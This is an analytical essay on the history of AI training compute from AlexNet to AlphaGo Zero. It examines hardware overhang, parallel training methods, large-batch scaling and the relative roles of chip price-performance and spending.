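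Raina and colleagues at Stanford trained deep belief networks, an early type of many-layered network that learns from unlabelled data. Published examples had between 1.6 and 3.8 million parameters, partly because training on an ordinary processor could take weeks. The team used a single GTX 280 gaming card with one gigabyte of memory. The main difficulty was moving data. When the team multiplied two matrices with a million entries each, the arithmetic took only 0.5% of the time, and copying numbers to and from the card took the rest. The team therefore kept all the parameters on the card permanently and sent over training examples in large batches.

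A graphics processor trained small networks about 13 times faster than a dual-core processor. For the largest network, with 45 million parameters, it was more than 70 times faster, and training on a million examples took 29 minutes instead of well over a day. A network with 100 million parameters could train in about one day instead of several weeks. Sparse coding, another way of learning from unlabelled data, ran only 5 to 15 times faster.

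A year later, a team in Switzerland used this speed to get better results from a decades-old method. Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010), in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, trained plain networks by backpropagation, which works backward from the error. They also used a GTX 280, and they slightly distorted the training images before each pass so that the network almost never trained on the same image twice. Their best network had 12 million parameters and misread 35 of 10,000 test digits, fewer than any earlier published system. It trained for 114.5 hours. The card ran the main calculations about 40 times faster than a standard processor, which would have needed around six months for the same job.

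The paper is some of the best evidence that usable capacity was lying idle. Cireşan and colleagues said one reason nobody had published results from very large plain networks was that such networks were next to impossible to train on ordinary processors. They broke the record with an existing algorithm, consumer graphics hardware and the software to program it. The run was still small. Its more than 10^15 parameter updates, at about six operations each, come to roughly 10^16 FLOP, around a fiftieth of AlexNet's total.

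AlexNet used two newer cards from the same product line in 2012. By then, CUDA had let researchers train networks on GPUs for about five years without rewriting the calculations as graphics operations. This period of neglect was much shorter than the thirty years of Moravec's freeze, and the programming tools were still immature in the first part of it.

### Google's 16,000 cores and Stanford's graphics cards

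At about the same time as AlexNet, Google was training neural networks on a far larger number of ordinary processors. Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) asked in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* whether a network could learn to recognise faces without labels showing which images contained them. They suspected that earlier attempts had failed because researchers shrank their networks and datasets to keep training times practical.

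"Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning" (2012) describes a network with a billion parameters, about 100 times more than other large networks of the time, trained on one frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos. Training used 1,000 machines with 16,000 processor cores for three days. Each copy of the network ran across 169 machines, and five copies processed different parts of the data and sent their updates to a shared store of parameters. The best single unit in the trained network distinguished faces from other images with 81.7% accuracy, compared with 64.8% for always answering "no face".

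The experiment used DistBelief, software that *Large Scale Distributed Deep Networks* (Dean, Corrado and colleagues, 2012) presented as a way to train on tens of thousands of cores. So at least one company was already able and willing to use a large cluster to train one network.

*Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* (Coates, Huval and colleagues, 2013) repeated much of the face experiment on three machines, each with four GTX 680 gaming cards, linked by a fast network called InfiniBand. The Stanford and Nvidia team included Andrew Ng, who had also worked on the Google study. Their 1.8-billion-parameter design was very close to Google's, but they trained its layers one after another instead of all together. Its best face unit reached 88.2% on a similar test. The Register (2013), a technology news site, put the cost of Google's equipment at around $1 million and said the new system needed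 a fraction of the resources.

Coates and colleagues' cluster of 12 graphics cards could train a billion-parameter network in a couple of days. Each card managed about 10^12 FLOP per second with well-written code, so 12 of them running without a pause for two days would perform about 2 × 10^18 operations, only four times as many as AlexNet's training took. Google used 1,000 machines to achieve a similar result. Comparing those machines with AlexNet's two graphics cards by number alone therefore gives a misleading picture of how much capacity each training run used.

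### A month on Titan and a month on Summit

To estimate the physical overhang in 2012, one can use a month on the largest computer built from GPUs as a stand-in for the physical ceiling. In November 2012 that computer was Titan, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. The world's gaming cards had more capacity in total, but they were spread across millions of separate computers.

Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *ORNL Supercomputer Named World's Most Powerful* (2012) lists 18,688 nodes, each with one K20X graphics chip. OpenAI used a rated speed of 3.5 × 10^12 FLOP per second for the closely related K20. The K20X was a little faster, so the estimate below is slightly low:

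18,688 chips × 3.5 × 10^12 FLOP per second × 0.33 × 30 days ≈ 5.6 × 10^22 FLOP

That is about 650 petaflop/s-days, or 110,000 times AlexNet's 0.0058.

Titan's speed rating has to be for the same numerical precision that AlexNet used. *No. 1 system in November 2012*, from the supercomputer-ranking organisation TOP500, lists Titan's peak speed as just over 27 petaflop/s. That rating is for the 64-bit numbers used in scientific simulations, whereas AlexNet's graphics cards worked with 32-bit numbers. Using the 64-bit figure would lower the ratio to about 46,000.

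Three factors make up the ratio. Titan had 9,344 times as many chips as AlexNet's computer, each chip was 2.2 times as fast, and a month is about 5.5 times as long as AlexNet's training run. The last factor doesn't reflect unused hardware, because AlexNet's developers could have run their own two cards for a month. For runs of equal length, the ratio is about 20,000. Titan was also announced shortly after AlexNet's results. According to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Titan* (2012), the machine was ten times as powerful as Jaguar, the laboratory's previous leading machine. If the same factor holds for 32-bit arithmetic, a month on Jaguar would have provided only about 11,000 times the computation used to train AlexNet.

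The later comparison is between AlphaGo Zero, from October 2017, and Summit, which Oak Ridge opened in 2018. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) lists 27,648 V100 chips in Summit. Nvidia rates the V100 at about 15.7 × 10^12 FLOP per second in 32-bit precision.

| | Titan and AlexNet | Summit and AlphaGo Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in the supercomputer | 18,688 | 27,648 |
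| 32-bit speed of each chip (FLOP per second) | 3.5 × 10^12 | 15.7 × 10^12 |
| One month at 33% utilisation (petaflop/s-days) | 650 | 4,300 |
| Training run (petaflop/s-days) | 0.0058 | 1,860 |
| Overhang ratio | about 110,000 | about 2.3 |

On these figures, the physical overhang had almost disappeared by 2018, but this result depends on using 32-bit arithmetic. The V100 has special units that multiply 16-bit numbers about eight times faster, and OpenAI's estimates of training compute count low-precision operations in full. Pilz and colleagues put Summit's 16-bit speed at 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP per second. This looks ten times too high, because they also give 2.0 × 10^20 for a later machine that they describe as more than 50 times faster. At 3.5 × 10^18, a month on Summit would be about 35,000 petaflop/s-days, or 19 times AlphaGo Zero's training compute.

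A ratio of 2 or 19 is tiny compared with 110,000, but 19 would still have left room for training compute to double more than four times. That much room may be normal. Pilz and colleagues found that from 2019 to 2025 the largest company-owned AI supercomputers were consistently about ten times as fast as the biggest training runs required. Developers may never close a gap of that size completely, since the owners of large machines also need them for experiments and other work.

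At 33% utilisation, Titan, the 2012 machine, would have taken less than four days to train Google's 2016 translation system, which used 79 petaflop/s-days if OpenAI's guessed multiplier is right. Neural Architecture Search would have taken less than two days, and AlphaGo Zero almost three months. Judged by operations alone, Titan could have carried out every run in OpenAI's series up to the end of 2016, but AlphaGo Zero was too large to be practical on it.

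### How much of Titan a researcher could have used

The figure of 110,000 is an upper bound on the usable overhang at Titan, and probably a very loose one. One reason is that Oak Ridge built Titan for research on materials, nuclear energy, combustion and climate, much as Moravec had expected in 1998. Other national laboratories let neural-network researchers use some of their GPUs, but on a far smaller scale. *Large-Scale Deep Learning on the YFCC100M Dataset* (Ni, Pearce and colleagues, 2015) describes a network with 15 billion parameters trained for eight days on 98 GPU nodes at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. That run, more than two years after Titan opened, used 784 node-days, while a month on all of Titan would have been about 560,000.

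Slow links between chips were another limit. Coates and colleagues gave the example of a network with 250 million parameters, which take up one gigabyte. If every card keeps its own copy of the network and works on different images, the cards must regularly exchange updates to the parameters. A card needs only milliseconds to process an image, but sending a gigabyte over ordinary Ethernet takes at least eight seconds, so the cards would spend nearly all their time waiting.

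Titan had much faster links than that, though The Register (2012) described its interconnect as a generation old. It achieved 65% of its peak speed on Linpack, the benchmark used to rank supercomputers, which shows that all of its nodes could work together on a single problem. But Linpack solves one enormous system of equations, and each chip does a lot of work between exchanges of data. Training a neural network takes many small steps, and the chips have to share results after nearly every one. Titan's Linpack result therefore doesn't show that it could have trained AlexNet, or a similar network, at 33% utilisation.

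Even with good links, the networks of the time could use only a limited number of chips. Coates and colleagues timed networks of different sizes on up to 64 GPUs. Those with billions of parameters ran much faster on more GPUs, but the smaller ones, the smallest of which had 185 million, gained little. AlexNet, with about 60 million parameters, was smaller still. Larger networks could use more chips, and the team trained one with 11 billion parameters on its full cluster in about three days. But its best units were worse at recognising faces, bodies and cats than those in the team's 1.8-billion-parameter network. The researchers concluded that they had not yet found a method that made good use of the extra size.

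Their cluster roughly indicates how much computing a training run could technically use in early 2013. If all 64 cards had sustained 10^12 FLOP per second for a month, they would have performed about 1.7 × 10^20 operations, or 330 times AlexNet's total. That is a substantial overhang, but it is about 300 times smaller than the one implied by Titan, and researchers could use it only by training networks much larger than any that had yet proved worth the effort.

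## How training spread from two chips to thousands

The steps of a training run have to happen in order, because each adjustment to the parameters starts from the result of the one before. More chips can shorten a step or let it cover more examples, but they can't run several steps at once. To use 1,000 graphics cards in 2012, a researcher would have needed a way to divide each step among them, links fast enough to combine their results, and a training method that benefited from steps that covered so many examples. Developers solved much of this over the next five years, and the number of chips in the largest runs rose from two to about 5,000.

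### Dividing a step among chips

In each step, the training program uses a batch of examples to compute a gradient, which lists how fast the error would rise if each parameter increased. The program then moves the parameters to lower the error, and a setting called the learning rate controls how far it moves them.

The usual way to share this work is data parallelism. Each chip holds a complete copy of the network and receives an equal part of the batch, so with eight chips and a batch of 256 images, each chip receives 32. Each chip computes a gradient from its own images. The chips then average their gradients and all make the same adjustment, so the copies stay identical.

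Exchanging gradients takes time, so the links between servers must be fast enough to keep up with the chips. *Accurate, Large Minibatch SGD* (Goyal, Dollár and colleagues, 2017), a paper from Facebook, estimates the speed needed for ResNet-50, an image-recognition network with about 25 million parameters and a gradient of 100 megabytes. With an efficient averaging scheme, each of *p* servers sends and receives 2 × (*p* − 1)/*p* times that amount, which is less than 200 megabytes however many servers take part. A chip spends about 0.12 seconds working backward through the network, so the link has to carry about 13 gigabits per second. Ordinary one-gigabit Ethernet is far too slow, but Facebook's servers had 50-gigabit links. The team also started averaging each layer's gradient as soon as it was ready, so most of the exchange took place while the chips were still computing the others.

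Adding chips without enlarging the batch soon stops helping. If 256 chips share 256 images, each chip processes a single image and then has to exchange as much data as before. Developers usually enlarge the batch as they add chips, but the benefit of a larger batch is also limited, and faster links can't remove that limit. The gradient from a batch is an estimate of the gradient over all the data. With a small batch the estimate is poor, and doubling the batch improves it a lot. Once the estimate is nearly exact, doubling the batch doubles the work but moves the parameters in almost the same direction.

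Another approach, model parallelism, puts different parts of one network on different chips, which pass intermediate results to each other. It helps only if the parts can work at the same time, but a layer normally has to wait for the output of the layer below it.

### Runs on up to 96 chips

OpenAI divided the years after 2012 into periods by how many chips the large runs used. From 2012 to 2014, most results used one to eight GPUs because few groups had the infrastructure to train on more. From 2014 to 2016, large-scale results used 10 to 100 GPUs, and using more had limited value because data parallelism gave diminishing returns. In 2016 and 2017, new methods greatly raised the limit, at least for some applications. The table gives the chips and days that OpenAI used in its estimates.

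| System | Date | Chips | Days | Chip-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (images) | September 2012 | 2 | 5.5 | 11 |
| Seq2Seq (translation) | September 2014 | 8 | 10 | 80 |
| Deep Speech 2 (speech recognition) | December 2015 | 16 | 5 | 80 |
| Google translation | September 2016 | 96 | 9 | about 860 |
| Xception (images) | autumn 2016 | 60 | 30 | 1,800 |
| Neural Architecture Search | November 2016 | 800 | 28 | 22,400 |

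Chip-days hardly grew between late 2014 and late 2015. They then rose 280-fold in less than a year.

Even on eight chips, developers could lose more than half of the potential speedup. In *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014) report that one GPU processed about 1,700 words per second when training their model, Seq2Seq, which they considered too slow. At that speed, their seven and a half passes through 652 million words would have taken about 33 days. They put each of the network's four layers on its own GPU and used four more for the last calculation, which chooses among 80,000 possible output words. The eight GPUs processed 6,300 words per second, only 3.7 times as many as one. *Addressing the Rare Word Problem in Neural Machine Translation* (2014) describes a deeper network that was split up in the same way and took 10 to 14 days to train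 on eight GPUs.

The speech-recognition project at the end of 2015 had much better software. *Deep Speech 2* (2015) describes a custom program for averaging gradients, which cut the averaging time for one pass through the data on eight GPUs from about 49,000 seconds to 2,500. The developers timed training on up to 128 GPUs and found that doubling the number of GPUs roughly halved the time per pass. But each GPU handled 64 recordings at once, so using 128 GPUs meant a batch of 8,192. For their actual training runs, they used only 8 or 16 GPUs, with batches of 512 or 1,024, "in order to converge to the best result". Their machines and software could have handled eight times as many chips, but they didn't have a training method that made using them worthwhile.

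Google's translation system combined both kinds of parallelism. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) describes twelve copies of the network on 96 GPUs, with the layers of each copy spread over its eight GPUs. Each copy processed batches of 128 sentence pairs and sent its updates to a shared set of parameters without waiting for the others. This avoided idle time, but some updates were based on slightly outdated parameters. Basic training took about six days and a further refinement stage about three.

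The need to run many chips in parallel also affected the network's design. A layer that reads a sentence in both directions gives the network more context, but the next layer can't start until both readings are complete. If every layer on the input side had worked this way, only two GPUs could have run that part in parallel, so the developers made only the bottom layer read in both directions.

### An hour on 256 GPUs

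In June 2017 Goyal and colleagues showed that image networks could be trained with much larger batches than people had thought. Training ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million labelled photographs, took 29 hours on eight GPUs with batches of 256 images. With batches of 8,192 on 256 GPUs it took one hour, and the network was almost equally accurate. Using 32 times as many chips made training 29 times faster, an efficiency of about 90%.

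The main change was a rule for the learning rate: if the batch becomes *k* times larger, multiply the learning rate by *k*. To see why this can work, compare *k* small steps with one large step over the same examples. Let *g₁* to *gₖ* be the gradients from the small batches and *η* the learning rate. The small steps move the parameters by

*η* × (*g₁* + *g₂* + … + *gₖ*)

The large step uses the average of the same gradients, so with a learning rate of *η′* it moves them by

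*η′* × (*g₁* + *g₂* + … + *gₖ*) / *k*

The two moves are equal if *η′* = *kη*, assuming the gradients would have been about the same if all were computed at the starting point. That assumption is false early in training, when the network changes quickly, so the team raised the learning rate gradually over the first five passes through the data.

| Batch | Learning rate | Error on test images |
|---|---|---|
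| 256 | 0.1 | 23.60% |
| 8,192 | 0.1 (unchanged) | 41.67% |
| 8,192 | 3.2 from the start | 24.84% |
| 8,192 | rising gradually to 3.2 | 23.74% |

The rule also had a limit. At a batch size of 16,384 the error rose to 24.79%, and above 65,536 training failed altogether. Using five times as many photographs did not noticeably raise the largest batch size that worked.

The 256-GPU run did the same amount of useful computation as the eight-GPU run, since both made 90 passes through the same images. Large batches matter for the growth of training compute because few developers will wait years for a result. At Facebook's efficiency, 256 GPUs could do in one month the work that would take eight GPUs nearly two and a half years.

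Other groups went further, reaching batches of 64,000 images on ImageNet by 2018. In translation, Ott, Edunov and colleagues (*Scaling Neural Machine Translation*, 2018) also used large batches, along with lower-precision arithmetic, to train a record-setting English–German system in 85 minutes on 128 GPUs.

### The gradient noise scale

The largest useful batch varies enormously between tasks. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018) proposed a way to predict it in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*. They compared the size of the gradient with how much it varies from one example to the next:

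noise scale = tr(Σ) / |*G*|²

Here *G* is the true gradient, averaged over all the data, and |*G*|² is its squared length. tr(Σ) is the variance of the gradients from single examples around *G*, summed over all the parameters. Averaging over a batch of *B* examples divides this variance by *B*, so when *B* equals the noise scale, the remaining noise is as large as the gradient itself. Enlarging the batch speeds up training almost in proportion while *B* is well below the noise scale, but the extra examples are nearly useless once *B* is well above it.

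McCandlish and colleagues then measured the actual turning point, which they called the critical batch size, by training networks with many different batches and tuning the learning rate for each. Rearranging their equation for the trade-off gives:

steps needed = fewest possible steps × (1 + critical batch / batch)

examples needed = fewest possible examples × (1 + batch / critical batch)

For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, they found an average critical batch size of about 15,000 images.

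| Batch | Steps, relative to the minimum | Examples processed, relative to the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 60 | 1.02 |
| 1,500 | 11 | 1.1 |
| 15,000 | 2 | 2 |
| 150,000 | 1.1 | 11 |

With 32 images on each chip, as Facebook had, a batch of 15,000 images occupies about 470 chips. Using ten times as many chips would make training only 1.8 times faster and require 5.5 times as many operations. Those operations would all count towards training compute but not towards the technical ceiling, because most of them would be wasted.

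Across the tasks tested, the average critical batch size ranged from 40 images, for a simple network that compresses and reconstructs pictures of house numbers, to an estimated 8 million or more frames, for the five-player version of the video game Dota 2. It tends to grow at least tenfold during a training run, because the gradient shrinks as the network improves while the noise does not. For ImageNet, it started at only about 1,000 images. Network size had little direct effect on it.

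These predictions are rough. They were derived by optimizing only the next training step and assuming a well-chosen learning rate, and the noise scale matched the measured critical batch size only to within about a factor of ten. For ImageNet, the noise scale was 30,000, twice the measured critical batch size, and other groups had trained with batches of 64,000 without losing accuracy. But the differences between tasks are far larger than these errors. The number of chips developers could use in a given year therefore depended heavily on what they wanted to train, and the technical ceiling rose partly because they chose harder problems.

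### Candidate networks and self-play

For a run of fixed length, the largest useful amount of computation on one network is roughly

steps that fit in the time × largest useful batch × operations per example

Large-batch training raised the second factor. The biggest runs of 2016 and 2017 mostly got around it.

In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, Zoph and Le (2016) used a small network, the controller, to propose designs for other networks. For each proposal, a GPU trained a network of that design on 45,000 small images and measured its accuracy on 5,000 others. The controller's parameters were then adjusted to make successful designs more likely. At any time, 800 networks were training on 800 GPUs, and the search tried 12,800 in total. Each network trained separately, and only its accuracy had to be sent back at the end. The batch limit applied to each network but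 didn't restrict how many could train at once.

Architecture search can also use only so many GPUs at once, because the controller that proposes the networks learns from earlier results. At one network per GPU, 800 GPUs train 12,800 networks in 16 rounds. With 12,800 GPUs, all the networks could train at once, but the controller would have to propose every design before any results came in, so the search would be no better than random guessing.

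Sources disagree on how long the search took. The survey *AutoML* (2019) and OpenAI both give 28 days, while the survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2023) gives two weeks. OpenAI's separate count of operations is consistent with about 20 days at 33% utilisation, which falls between the two. The method was wasteful because it trained each network from scratch. *AutoML* describes a later, more efficient version in which the candidate networks share parameters.

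AlphaGo Zero got around the batch limit by generating its own training data, playing Go against itself. For each move, it searched through possible continuations, using its network to judge positions and suggest moves. Developers then trained the network to predict the moves the search preferred and the winner of the game. OpenAI calls this approach expert iteration because the network learns to imitate the search, which plays better than the network alone. Because of the search, each position in the training data required many runs of the network before training on it began.

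*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) lists the hardware used for AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero. AlphaZero used 5,000 of Google's first-generation TPUs, chips designed for neural networks, to play games, and 64 second-generation TPUs to train the network. The training batch was 4,096 positions, or 64 per training chip, an ordinary size for 2017. Almost 99% of the chips were playing games and never had to average gradients. They needed only a recent copy of the network and sent back finished games.

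AlphaGo Zero's self-play required even less coordination. The best player so far generated the games, and a newly trained network replaced it only after beating it by a margin of 55%. Silver and colleagues write that AlphaGo Zero trained for 100 times as long as AlphaZero. That is about a month if they mean the eight hours AlphaZero needed to overtake an earlier Go program. To perform 1,860 petaflop/s-days of computation in that time, AlphaGo Zero's chips would have had to sustain about 56 petaflop/s, some 50 times the rate of the architecture search.

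### Whether the spare capacity was usable

These runs suggest that the speed of the surge depended on how quickly researchers invented ways to train one network on many chips. The computing capacity existed in 2012, but nobody could have used much of it on a single network. As researchers improved their software and training methods, the number of chips they could use in one run rose from a handful to thousands, and the largest runs grew accordingly. If this explanation is right, calling the idle machines of 2012 an overhang exaggerates what anyone could have done with them.

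Deep Speech 2 is good evidence for this reading because its developers had tested their system on 128 GPUs but chose to train on at most 16. The timing also fits. Among the runs in the table that trained a single network, the largest grew from 11 chip-days in 2012 to 1,800 in autumn 2016. Architecture search, which trained hundreds of networks at once, then used about 12 times as many chip-days.

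Defenders of the overhang explanation can reply that researchers developed the methods quickly because they had cheap chips to test them on. Several of the methods were neither new nor difficult. Alex Krizhevsky, one of AlexNet's developers, had already used the learning-rate rule by 2014, though according to Goyal and colleagues his error rose by 1% when he enlarged the batch from 128 to 1,024. Their gradual increase in the learning rate was a simple addition, and they took their schemes for averaging gradients from research on parallel computers published between 1994 and 2005. McCandlish and colleagues point out that for several years researchers trained on ImageNet and Atari games with much smaller batches than necessary, because large batches work only after careful tuning. Researchers had to train the same network many times with different settings to discover this, which is much easier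 when chips are cheap.

Testing large batches didn't always require a large cluster. For batches of about 12,000 or more, Goyal and colleagues used a single server with eight GPUs. It processed each batch in portions and added up the gradients before adjusting the parameters, which gives the same result as a large cluster but takes longer. A university group with one such machine could have found the batch-size limit for ImageNet. Cheap chips probably sped up the search for methods, but having the hardware was not enough, since researchers used unnecessarily small batches for years when they could have tested larger ones.

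One of the two biggest methods, architecture search, could have run on hardware that existed in 2012. It needed no fast links, and its K40 chips, which OpenAI rates at 4.2 × 10^12 FLOP per second, were only a little faster than those in the Titan supercomputer. A small part of Titan could have run the whole search in 2012 if Zoph and Le's method had existed and Oak Ridge had agreed, so that capacity was spare. AlphaZero, the other method, played its games on 5,000 chips of a kind that nobody could have bought or borrowed in 2012.

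## How much of the growth came from better chips and how much from more money

A laboratory can carry out a larger training run because each dollar buys more computation or because it spends more dollars. If its chips keep running at about the same fraction of their rated speed,

growth in training compute = growth in price-performance × growth in spending

Spending here means the amortised cost of a run, which is the share of the hardware's purchase price attributable to it. If a laboratory uses a $1,000 machine for a tenth of its working life, the amortised cost is $100. The overhang explanation holds only if spending, rather than price-performance, accounts for most of the 300,000-fold rise.

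### Price-performance between 2012 and 2017

Carey assumed in 2018 that the cost of computation falls tenfold every 4 to 12 years, taking both figures from AI Impacts. The 4-year figure is an average for computing in general over a quarter of a century, while the 12-year figure describes hardware in the years just before he wrote. At these rates, price-performance improved between 2.7-fold and 19-fold over the 61 months from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, so spending must have grown between 16,000-fold and 110,000-fold.

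The slow end probably fits these years better. AI Impacts' *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* found that the price of the cheapest GPU computing fell by about 17% a year, or tenfold in 12.5 years. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance*, a 2022 study by Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu, used a much larger dataset of 470 GPU models released between 2006 and 2021 and found that price-performance doubled every 2.46 years (95% interval 2.24 to 2.72). For the 26 models that researchers commonly used for machine learning, it doubled every 2.07 years. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu preferred the figure for all GPUs because they suspected that the machine learning rate was faster partly because laboratories chose better cards over time.

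| Trend | Rate | Price-performance growth over 61 months | Spending growth needed for 300,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carey, fast end | tenfold in 4 years | 19-fold | 16,000-fold |
| GPUs used in machine learning | doubling in 2.07 years | 5.5-fold | 55,000-fold |
| All GPUs | doubling in 2.46 years | 4.2-fold | 72,000-fold |
| Best-value GPU of each month | doubling in 2.95 years | 3.3-fold | 91,000-fold |
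| Carey, slow end | tenfold in 12 years | 2.7-fold | 110,000-fold |

The two factors multiply, so it makes sense to compare them in orders of magnitude. Training compute rose by about 5.5 orders of magnitude. Improved price-performance contributed 8% to 23% of that rise using Carey's range, and 11% using the trend for all GPUs.

Even on a much more optimistic estimate of chip progress, most of the growth would have had to come from spending. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, claimed that GPUs improve 25-fold every five years, which people call Huang's law. If that rate applied to price-performance, spending would still have had to grow about 12,000-fold. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) argues that Huang's law also mixes speeds measured at different numerical precisions, which nearly doubles the apparent rate of progress.

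### The few dollars behind AlexNet

One can check this split by estimating what the first and last runs cost. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) gives a simple formula:

hardware cost = purchase price × training time / time until replacement

It assumes that developers replace their hardware after two years. If AlexNet's two graphics cards cost $500 each, then five and a half days of training used up about $7.50 of their value ($1,000 × 5.5 / 730). Electricity would have roughly doubled this, because a computer drawing half a kilowatt for that long uses 66 kilowatt-hours, which cost about $8.60 at the average American price in 2020.

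The card price is an assumption, but only a very large error in it would matter. If the cards had cost twice as much, the hardware cost would be $15, still a tiny fraction of any estimate for AlphaGo Zero.

### AlphaGo Zero, from $600,000 to $35 million

Published figures for AlphaGo Zero differ by a factor of almost 60, mostly because they measure different things.

Some of the cost figures are purchase prices for hardware. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, said the company trained AlphaGo Zero on hardware that cost as much as $35 million and was shared with other projects. *Nature*'s news story *Self-taught AI is best yet at strategy game Go* gives his estimate as $25 million, apparently for only four TPUs. That can't be right, because *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that each TPU cost Google about $5,000. The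 $25 million presumably covers the training hardware. At $5,000 each, it would buy 5,000 TPUs, the number that played games for AlphaZero. OpenAI believed in 2018 that the largest training runs used hardware bought for single-digit millions of dollars, but it did not list those runs, and the figure looks too low for AlphaGo Zero.

*How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* starts from rental prices. It estimates that a smaller, three-day version of the experiment needed 6,380 TPUs for self-play, which would cost about $3 million at Google's public price of $6.50 per TPU per hour. The full version ran for about 40 days and played 29 million games instead of 4.9 million, with a network twice as deep, so it would have cost about 12 times as much, or $35 million. The match with Hassabis's figure is probably a coincidence. Carey guessed that renting costs ten times what Google pays to use its own machines,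 which gave him about $3 million for the final run. Including preliminary experiments, he settled on roughly $10 million.

Other estimates come from dividing the number of operations by the number that a dollar buys. Epoch AI got $1.5 million this way in its 2023 study, which also cites an estimate of $2.8 million by Ajeya Cotra and Tom Davidson. They used the same operation count but assumed that a dollar bought about half as much computation.

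The lowest figure comes from the first version of the 2024 cost study, in which Cottier and colleagues put AlphaGo Zero at $600,000. They assumed that hardware loses about 28% of its value each year because newer chips offer more speed per dollar:

amortised cost ≈ value at the start of training × 0.32 × training time in years

| Estimate | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Hassabis | $25 million or $35 million | buying the hardware |
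| OpenAI | $1 million to $9 million | buying the hardware for the largest runs of 2018 |
| Public rental price | $35 million | renting TPUs for the 40-day run |
| Carey | about $3 million | Google's own cost for the final run |
| Cotra and Davidson | $2.8 million | hardware cost of the final run |
| Epoch AI (2023) | $1.5 million | hardware cost of the final run |
| Cottier and colleagues, first version | $600,000 | loss of hardware value, plus energy |

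Most of these numbers are compatible. Forty days is 5.5% of a two-year working life, so the amortised cost of hardware bought for $25–35 million is $1.4–1.9 million, close to Epoch AI's 2023 estimate. The 2024 study's method also gives a figure consistent with $600,000. It implies that first-generation TPUs had lost about half their value before training began in 2017 and that 40 days would use up 3.5% of the rest, which is about $600,000 for hardware that originally cost $35 million.

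Epoch AI nevertheless suspected in its 2023 study that the true cost was at least $17 million, because DeepMind's other projects had probably used about as much computation on the same machines as AlphaGo Zero. But machines that last two years can do many 40-day runs, and DeepMind seems to have had plenty of other work for them. *DeepMind has yet to find out how smart its AlphaGo Zero AI* (2017) quotes Hassabis on why the company stopped training before the program reached its limit: "We needed the computers for something else." An amortised cost between $600,000 and $3 million is more plausible.

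### Why the multiples differ

The growth in spending depends on which of these costs one compares.

| Basis | AlexNet | AlphaGo Zero | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase price, from Hassabis | $1,000 | $25–35 million | 25,000- to 35,000-fold |
| Purchase price, from OpenAI | $1,000 | $1–9 million | 1,000- to 9,000-fold |
| Amortised over two years, from Hassabis | $7.50 | $1.4–1.9 million | 180,000- to 250,000-fold |
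| Amortised, from Carey | $7.50 | $3 million | 400,000-fold |

Purchase prices grew less than amortised costs because AlphaGo Zero also used its hardware for about seven times as long as AlexNet did. Separating the contributions of price-performance and spending requires amortised costs for both systems. Dividing DeepMind's $35 million purchase price by AlexNet's $7.50 amortised cost would give a misleading increase of nearly five million-fold, because it compares the price of a whole installation with the cost of using two cards for a few days.

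Even the amortised figures look too high, because if spending grew 180,000-fold or more, price-performance didn't even double in five years. This is partly because Hassabis's totals probably include servers and networking, which Cottier and colleagues estimate roughly double the price of the chips alone. If we also double AlexNet's cost to cover the rest of the computer, spending grew between 90,000-fold and 130,000-fold, near the slow end of Carey's range.

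The other reason is that AlexNet's gaming cards were cheap for their speed. For each data-centre card, the table uses the highest speed that Cottier and colleagues list, which is in 32-bit arithmetic for the K80 and 16-bit for the two later cards.

| Card | Rated speed (FLOP per second) | Price | FLOP per second per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTX 580, used for AlexNet | 1.6 × 10^12 | $500 (assumed) | 3.2 × 10^9 |
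| K80, 2014 | 8 × 10^12 | $5,000 | 1.6 × 10^9 |
| P100, 2016 | 19 × 10^12 | $5,699 | 3.3 × 10^9 |
| V100, 2018 | 125 × 10^12 | $11,458 | 10.9 × 10^9 |

A laboratory that moved from gaming cards to K80s got five times the speed per card but, at list price, only half the speed per dollar. Epoch AI's 2023 study found a similar gap, with speed per dollar for Nvidia's data-centre cards lower than the trend for all GPUs by a factor of about 2.5. Epoch AI noted that these cards communicate faster with each other, which speed per dollar doesn't measure, and that large customers probably negotiated lower prices.

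Xception, an image network from autumn 2016, was trained on 60 K80s for 30 days. At the 2016 price of $3,700 per card, the hardware cost $222,000, and the run used up about $9,100 of its value. That is 1,200 times AlexNet's $7.50, but Xception used only about 860 times as much computation. Its cards were faster than AlexNet's but cost more per unit of computation, so better chips did not increase compute per dollar for this run.

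### Spending growth before and after 2016

Spending on the largest runs grew 16,000- to 110,000-fold over 61 months, an average of about 7- to 10-fold a year. Carey's own result is a tenfold increase every 1.1 to 1.4 years, or about 5- to 8-fold a year. This is slightly too slow because his formula treats 0.97 as the number of tenfold increases in compute per year, when it is the number of years per tenfold increase. Correcting the error gives a tenfold increase in spending every 1.05 to 1.28 years, or about 6- to 9-fold a year.

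AlphaGo Zero raises these rates, as it does the growth rate of compute. Measured from AlexNet to Xception instead, amortised hardware cost still grew five- to sixfold a year.

Later growth was much slower. Cottier and colleagues estimated the cost of 41 frontier models, defined as those among the ten largest by training compute at release. Amortised hardware and energy costs rose 2.4-fold a year from 2016 to the end of 2023. The first version of the study, with 45 models, gave the same rate and a 95% interval of 2.0 to 3.1. *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months* (Cottier and Rahman, 2024) reports a slightly faster trend of about 2.8-fold a year.

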